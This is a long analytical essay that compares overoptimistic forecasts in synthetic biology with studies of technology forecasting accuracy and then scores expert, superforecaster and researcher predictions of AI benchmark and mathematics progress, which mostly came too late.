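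Roberta Kwok's *Five hard truths for synthetic biology*, published in *Nature* in January 2010, is still the standard criticism of the idea of genetic parts. Kwok wrote that researchers had not properly measured many of the parts, that circuits built from them behaved unpredictably, that the circuits soon became too complex to manage, that many parts did not suit the cells that received them, and that random variation could upset the whole system. The article includes the quotation "The field has had its hype phase. Now it needs to deliver". Thirteen years later, Hanson and de Lorenzo found their own list of the field's shortcomings "uncomfortably close" to Kwok's.

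The genes in a cell share a limited supply of energy and protein-making machinery. A biologist can measure one gene on its own and write a simple equation for its output. With ten added genes, each takes resources from the others, the cell grows more slowly, and the equations stop holding. Cells with mutations that disable or remove the added genes then multiply fastest. *Bottom-Up Construction of Complex Biomolecular Systems With Cell-Free Synthetic Biology* describes how a part that looks self-contained loses that property as the system grows. So forecasts that extrapolated from small circuits were most wrong about the large ones that investors cared about.

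The field's successes came mostly from trial and error. *Real-World Synthetic Biology* describes how researchers first built the microbe that makes the malaria drug's precursor. They added one feature at a time, measured the effect and kept the best strain, without a predictive model or parts from a standard catalogue. Knowledge of whole cells is still limited. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that the simplest and most studied microbes require more than seventy genes whose function nobody knows.

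A sceptic about AI can fairly answer that neural networks are no better understood than cells. Researchers cannot say which of a model's billions of adjustable numbers make it good at law, and they often cannot predict which skills a larger model will gain. If the cell engineers' forecasts failed because the engineers did not understand how cells work, AI forecasts should be at risk for the same reason.

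Training a language model does not require that understanding. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real word, then adjusts each of the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody has to know why the final numbers work. The error also falls in a regular way as computation increases. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that it was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation spent on training, so each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by about 11%. Organism design has no close equivalent. Ginkgo's "Knight's Law" counted how many designs the company could test, which does not predict how good the best one will be.

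This answers the sceptic better on general capability than on any particular skill, because the formula predicts errors in guessing text. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, but it did worse on mathematics and science tests than smaller models the company had trained to reason step by step. Progress continued, but partly through a method the formula did not cover.

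Biologists have a method that resembles AI training, called adaptive laboratory evolution. They grow microbes under stress, such as heat or acid, and keep the survivors, without needing to know which genes matter. According to He et al., this takes hundreds to thousands of generations, and gains in toughness may come with slower growth. The method also favours whatever helps a cell multiply, and making a product for humans usually doesn't. AI developers can train directly on almost any score a computer can calculate. So the obstacle in biology was partly ignorance and partly the lack of a quick, relevant score.

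A problem like Kwok's also arises when AI systems take on tasks with many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time, if errors are independent and it cannot catch them. Models that check their own work do better, but a forecast that extrapolates from success on short tasks can go wrong in the same way as one that extrapolated from small gene circuits.

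### Slow experiments

Automation made the early part of biological work much faster. Zymergen reported running ten times as many experiments a week as a conventional laboratory, according to Partnership on AI's *Zymergen*. It aimed to launch products in half the time and at a tenth of the cost of traditional chemical companies. But Biofuels Digest's *Zy Spy an IPO* notes that customers would take 8 to 18 months to sample its product Hyaline and decide whether to buy it. If laboratory work takes up a third of a project, making it ten times faster shortens the whole project by only 30%.

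Later tests are slow for reasons that robots do not remove. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* explains that microbes can go through a round of design and testing in weeks or even days. Plants take longer because they have to grow. Hanson and de Lorenzo point out that even a microbial product eventually has to be shown to work in a farmer's field or a patient's gut.

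Feedback on software and mathematics can take seconds, because a computer can run a program's tests or mark an answer. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model largely on such problems. The advantage of fast feedback shrinks as tasks get longer, because nobody can mark a month's work in seconds, especially when its quality is a matter of judgment. It largely disappears when the work is physical. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and at the end of 2025 its successor, Waymo, was selling driverless rides to the public in only about five American urban areas.

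In laboratory science, AI faces the same bottleneck as synthetic biology. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that 16% of the antibodies designed by the AI model Chai-2 work, compared with under 1% of the candidates in traditional screening. That saves many experiments, but someone still has to run the rest, and the review identifies testing AI-generated biology as a bottleneck. Spannenkrebs, Eiermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the loop* that even in automated laboratories, people usually still had to collate and analyse the data before the next round of experiments, and built software to take over that step.

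Ginkgo reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 has since run experiments in its automated laboratory and beaten the best human result in cell-free protein synthesis by 40%. This is a real advance, though Ginkgo sells both the laboratory and the resulting chemical mixture. The task was also a favourable one, because cell-free synthesis makes protein without living cells, so there is no wait for cells to grow. Ginkgo says in its letter that better AI models of cells will need more laboratory data, and that most laboratory work is still manual, slow and prone to error. Synthetic biology's record is therefore a much stronger reason to discount a forecast that AI will soon cure a disease than a forecast that it will soon write better software.

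| Cause of error in synthetic biology | Present in AI capability forecasts? | Present in AI impact forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters needed to raise money | Yes, in companies' forecasts, though outsiders can soon test the models | Yes, and outsiders can check much less |
| Falling input costs mistaken for falling product costs | Mostly no | Partly, where people must check or finish the work |
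| Production steps left to others | No | Yes |
| Cheap existing rivals | No | Partly: human labour is expensive, but ordinary software and rival models are cheap |
| Parts that behaved differently when combined | Weakly, since training does not require design from parts | Partly, in long chains of steps |
| Slow experiments | Little in software, yes in robotics and laboratory work | Yes, where results depend on physical trials or customers' testing |

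## Do technologists overpredict in other fields?

The strong version of the argument is that technologists overpredict even when they have nothing to sell. Synthetic biology cannot test this, because nearly everyone who made forecasts about it stood to gain from them. But researchers have scored old forecasts in other fields one by one. The share that came true ranges from under 10% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers scored the forecasts.

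### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The panel rated the forecasts of satellite television and widespread business use of computers well, and gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

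About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with below about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing already getting better and cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that extending the 1966 pace of change would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

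Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to come true. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. They rated these as even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning a 17% to 83% chance, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. Untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are less overconfident than that, since they are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

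Every miss on the list is an overprediction because the list contains only predictions that something would happen. Technologies that it left out but that arrived anyway don't count as misses. Most lists of old forecasts have this flaw, so they are a poor test of whether technologists lean towards optimism.

### Weapons for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory reported a much higher score. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts of ground warfare in 2020 and found 81. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own areas from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A weapon counted as real if someone in any developed country had built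 it and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or started using it, even experimentally.

The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. Forecasts about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright found the same divide in forecasts that different people had made about thirty years earlier.

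Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the weapon existed, even if no army had adopted it, which made the grading more generous. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available", which made it stricter. The forecasts could not all have been right, because two sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on air or ground platforms. Kott and Perconti think the worst limitation of their study is that they did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

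A fairer test would include things that forecasters expected *not* to happen. Kott and Perconti mention a small test of this kind. In 1981, forecasters said that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18.

### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a harder test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Their work grew out of a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They counted a forecast as successful only if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event predicted ten years ahead had to happen seven to thirteen years after the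 forecast, and one predicted two years ahead had to happen within about seven months of its predicted date.

By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. The gap between 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% is smaller than it looks, because the two studies scored early arrivals differently. A weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 that appeared in 2005 would have counted as a hit for Kott and Perconti but as a miss for Fye and colleagues.

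Fye and colleagues' rule could detect errors in both directions, and they found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence against the strong version, but it probably covers only events that happened, since the others have no date to compare. Forecasts of events that never happened were too optimistic, so including them would shift the results towards overprediction by an amount that depends on how many there were.

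The same study found that asking experts was the best way to predict whether something would happen, while fitting trends to data was the best way to predict when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up from the same research group. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he concludes that very little can be learned from such exercises, because forecasters rarely said how confident they were, nobody knows how hard the questions seemed at the time, and much of the wording is too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because the forecasters never said what counted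 as reliable, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (the true figure was about 370).

### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Predictions by people with nothing to sell are harder to find. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examines those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their novels rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research, a small consultancy, gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It gave undated predictions the average horizon of the author's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

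Leaving out the ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky also gives separate figures for predictions of what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture:

| Writer | Capability: right / wrong | Share right | Effects on economy and culture: right / wrong | Share right |
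|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 73% | 12 / 25 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 51% | 44 / 66 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 41% | 5 / 21 | 19% |
| All three | 110 / 106 | 51% | 61 / 112 | 35% |

All three predicted capability better than impact, although none had a company to promote. So fundraising may not explain all of the gap in accuracy between capability and impact forecasts in synthetic biology. It may also be harder to predict how people will use a technology than what it will be able to do.

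Karnofsky calls the overall record fine, but he has an interest in that result, since he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and wants people to take such long-range claims seriously. Arb's marks are also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin went into orbit twelve years later. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post of the review pointed out that Arb had marked this prediction wrong.

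Dan Luu checked the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. The widely repeated figure of 86% for Kurzweil comes from the same list of predictions. Other people assessed the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that they found about as many right as wrong for 2009, and almost three wrong for every one right for 2019.

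Whatever the exact figure, Kurzweil did overpredict. Luu cites his 2001 claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade, so that people would stop running out of time. The actual rise was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not speeding up. Luu thinks futurists who apply one big idea to every subject predict badly, while people with deep knowledge of a single field do better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. Luu chose the better forecasters from memory and warns that this may bias the comparison. Still, the comparison counts against the claim that closeness to a technology is what makes people overpredict.

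### Energy costs that fell too fast

The clearest case of specialists underpredicting progress comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The others came from four simple models that used only past data.

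Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The others used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. When production also grows by a fixed percentage each year, the two laws give the same cost curve.

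The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were usually closer. But both were too pessimistic. Their central forecasts for 2019 were higher than the real cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was that government policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once, which neither the experts nor the models had allowed for.

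Six technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and their costs tend to move together, so this may be closer to one surprise than to five. But other work agrees. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models of the energy economy have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their cost. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) found that recent projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic. However, forecasters have been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

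The models' success supports a particular kind of outside view, one that forecasts a technology from its own history. They predicted the price of solar panels from earlier solar panel prices, not from the fate of other hyped technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such models on 62 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what followed. Wright's law did best.

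Experts can still help forecast costs without predicting them directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists judge only how complex a technology's parts are and how much those parts must be altered for each customer. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies of that type. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

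### The human genome

The Human Genome Project is evidence against the view that promoters always promise too much. When it began in 1990, Congress heard that it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. NHGRI, the US government institute that led the American effort, says it finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, both figures in 1991 dollars. It took about 0.8 times as long as planned. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the project's leaders had to rewrite their first five-year plan after three years because work was going faster than expected.

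The people who gave Congress that date wanted its money, so this was a capability forecast made by promoters. But anyone asking a legislature for fifteen years of funding has good reason to allow plenty of time, because the legislature will still be there when the date passes. Zymergen, by contrast, was running out of cash and needed investors to believe in next year's sales.

NHGRI's *2003: Human Genome Project Completed* defines a "finished" sequence as one with no more than one error in 10,000 letters and a small number of short gaps where the machines of the time could not read the DNA. Researchers did not publish a sequence without gaps until 2022, seventeen years after the project's 2005 target.

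Around 2000, Francis Collins, who then led NHGRI, made dated predictions that turned out too optimistic about medicine but too cautious about the price of sequencing DNA. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, checked them twenty years later. Collins expected sequencing a person's genome to cost less than $1,000 by 2030, and the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. He predicted that by 2020 doctors would check a patient's genes for drug reactions before writing a prescription, but the practice was still rare that year. He also expected gene therapy to work for a few conditions by 2010, but the first American approval for an inherited disease came in 2017.

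### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Famous cases can support either side. Muehlhauser noticed that writers list forecasts that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting works, and failures if they doubt it. Funk cites several failures, including nanotechnology and nuclear fusion. By 2019, fusion had received more than $30 billion from the US government and similar sums from Europe without generating any electricity. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that technology forecasts are far too optimistic in general, but gives mobile phones as a counterexample, since their success surprised even some of their promoters.

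People rarely call a technology "hyped" once it has worked, so lists of hyped technologies consist mostly of failures. Promoters of the internet made extravagant claims in the 1990s, but hardly anyone now puts it in the same class as fusion. Suppose promoters push 100 technologies and 45 succeed, as with Kahn and Wiener's list. Someone who later collects the "hyped" ones will draw them from the 55 failures and find a failure rate of 100%. They would find the same rate if only 5 had succeeded, or 95, so it doesn't help predict whether the next technology will succeed.

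Synthetic biology came into the argument because of its bankruptcies, but a fair comparison class has to be chosen by a test that someone could have applied on the day of the forecast, such as every field that had raised a billion dollars by a given year, or every item in a published list. MIT Technology Review's lists of coming breakthroughs pass that test, and they don't favour the optimists. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found the magazine's forecasts poor, and attributed this to its habit of looking for breakthroughs in new science when steady improvement in electronic parts would have been a better guide.

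Optimists make the opposite mistake when they remember only the experts who wrongly called something impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used such stories to argue that expert doubt about a technology is weak evidence against it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and three years later he produced one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later.

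Critics have replied that a handful of stories is a tiny, non-random sample of the history of forecasting. It leaves out, for example, the physicists who correctly dismissed cold fusion in 1989. The stories are also less clear-cut than they sound. Rutherford may have been playing down an idea he thought dangerous, and reading his dismissal set Szilard thinking. When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten per cent, so the event happening doesn't prove him wrong. Wright was speaking privately in a low moment. Some famous errors may never have happened. GEN repeats the story that Bill Gates said in 1981 that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, which Gates denies.

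Defenders of Ord and Yudkowsky reply that most people take "remote possibility" to mean far less than ten per cent, so the public would have been badly misled either way. They also argue that even hand-picked cases set a minimum for how often technologies surprise people. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of such technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. That seems right, but 2% is a reason to keep an open mind and far too low to justify ignoring experts.

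There is a better argument than anecdotes for expecting some pessimists to be wrong. Gwern points out in *Technology Forecasting* that critics tend to treat a technology as a chain of steps that must all succeed, when its developers usually need only one of several routes to work. If the outcomes are independent, ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed about 35% of the time, while ten alternative routes that each have a 10% chance will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The synthetic yeast genome, which needs all sixteen chromosomes, is a chain, while the DNA engineering milestones were closer to a set of alternative routes.

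### What is left of the rule

Technologists overpredict in some ways, but not as a general rule. People who list the technologies that will exist in about thirty years have tended to get around half of them right. Herman Kahn and Wiener, who came close to giving odds, were far more confident than that hit rate would justify. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal summary of many old predictions, concludes that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and hardly able to predict the social consequences. It adds that educated opinion nearly always underrated what would become possible.

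The rule fails most clearly for technologies with a long, measured record of getting better or cheaper. Forecasts about computing were the most accurate in all three studies that compared fields, and specialists in solar power and batteries were too cautious. A forecast that extends such a record deserves a smaller discount than one that depends on something nobody has done before. AI capability forecasts can often be based on a measured trend of this kind, while forecasts of AI's effect on jobs or profits usually have much less evidence behind them.

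## How did independent forecasts of AI capabilities turn out?

There are far more independent forecasts of AI than of synthetic biology. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, economists, experienced forecasters and members of the public what AI would be able to do and by when, and many of their answers can now be scored. Most forecasts of test results were too low, though a few were too high. In mathematics, some forecasts predicted results decades later than they happened.

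### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of those subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people who had made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

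By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on four about AI's test results. Three of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the chance that each group assigned to what happened.

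| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who misjudged that would have got all four wrong. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters made one large mistake, but much weaker evidence that they make such mistakes habitually.

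The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

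The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on all six of these questions. This put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Marking down the experts' forecasts because enthusiasts tend to exaggerate would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI ones worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formulas, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the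 median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but the median was still no more accurate than continuing the trend. Simple models also mostly beat specialists at forecasting energy costs.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers a new set of questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The Institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

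Not all of the forecasters were independent, as twenty of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But industry staff gave much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers, so having a stake in AI seems to have made little difference here. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Giving them less weight to correct for this hardly changed the results.

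One early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. When the panel answered, the best model solved 19% of them. The median expert forecast 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

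Todd sits on the panel and has argued publicly since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so this conclusion supports his existing view. But he also reports his own mistakes, including his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts but still far too low.

The panel's programming forecast failed even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score models would achieve on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

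A reader of that report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, just two more than the four best earlier models had solved between them. That makes the jump look less dramatic, but the experts' forecast for all of 2026 was also about two problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher still, at 53%, perhaps because the problems change over time.

The panel has also forecast time horizons, METR's measure of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel began its eighth survey on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from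 superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and judged in October that this was on track.

In the same survey, the median expert expected models to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, so they seem to have learned more from the surprises since then.

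Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts underestimated progress, and they probably apply to many of the others. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is doubling at regular intervals, the step from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as the step from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds another two points will forecast 6% when the answer is 8%, and the gap widens with every doubling. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both.

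### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 replied. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and playing poker well enough to win a world championship. Alexander scored their forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the median researcher's estimate of when AI would have a 50% chance of having reached each milestone. By his count, the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late, and their estimate of 2023 for the history essay was exactly right. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

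The earlier forecasts look well informed and unbiased. But Grace's team put the same questions to about 740 researchers in 2022, and nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast while none arrived later. ChatGPT met five of the nine three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. Three others had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027.

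Counting nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the bias. The earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late yet when Alexander scored the forecasts. Stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. If they had been tracking real progress towards fixed dates, their forecast dates would have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022. If they had been saying "about six years from now" both times, the dates would have moved six years later. The typical date moved three years later. Forecasts made this way are good when progress happens to match them, which may be the only reason the 2016 forecasts did well, and poor when progress speeds up.

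The answers also depend a lot on wording. In 2016 the median researcher said that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. When Grace asked instead about machines that could do every occupation, which she regarded as the same question, the answer was 2138. Medians from these surveys are therefore imprecise, and a miss of a few years means little. After ChatGPT, researchers moved their date for human-level AI thirteen years earlier, to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 respondents by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.

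### Famous open problems

Mathematics produced the biggest misses. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, and in 2022 the median was 2037. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives their median estimate as about 2054.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, with a prize for each. In September 2026, AI solved the one that asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, and that the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November.

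Measured from December 2024, the researchers had forecast that the event would take about 29 years, and it took less than two. That is a slippage (actual time divided by forecast time) of about 0.06, compared with about 10 for the last chromosome of the synthetic yeast genome. Even with a generous allowance for the imprecision of survey answers, the researchers' error is so large that it is hard to attribute to wording.

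The expert panel did better than the researchers, but not well. In August and September 2025, 277 of its experts forecast the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Todd's forecast was 7% by December 2027.

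In their written reasons, many panelists with low forecasts relied on the base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another between the survey and the end of 2030 was about 19%, almost the same as the panel's median for AI. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it a poor guide. They pointed to the Olympiad gold medals, to FrontierMath, and to a remark in January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems. The sceptics replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything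 serious on these problems.

Some of the panel's caution came from the prize rules rather than the mathematics. The Clay Institute requires at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, and several forecasters thought this made an award by 2027, or even by 2030, almost impossible. The panel's figures therefore somewhat understate how likely its members thought a proof was. The rules don't explain the caution of the researchers in the December 2024 survey, unless many of them also read the question as being about the award.

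### Forecasts that were too high

The forecasting website Metaculus has a less one-sided record. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts there, with prize money, on 111 questions about AI progress over periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and the forecasts on them showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

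When these forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. More results fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th percentile and the median. If their ranges had been sound, most of the results below the median would have been above the 10th percentile.

It is unclear how much these misses matter. The questions on computing power used a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and do little AI training. Counts of research papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI got far less money and attention. Still, the misses show that a group with an interest in AI and prizes for accuracy could be too optimistic about things expected to accompany AI progress. In 2021, an earlier analysis of 64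 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs of the same optimism.

Enthusiasts sometimes overpredict too. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress for the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior, with most having some experience in AI but few having more than five years. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Most had no company to promote, but they were the independent group most likely to overpredict.

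| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
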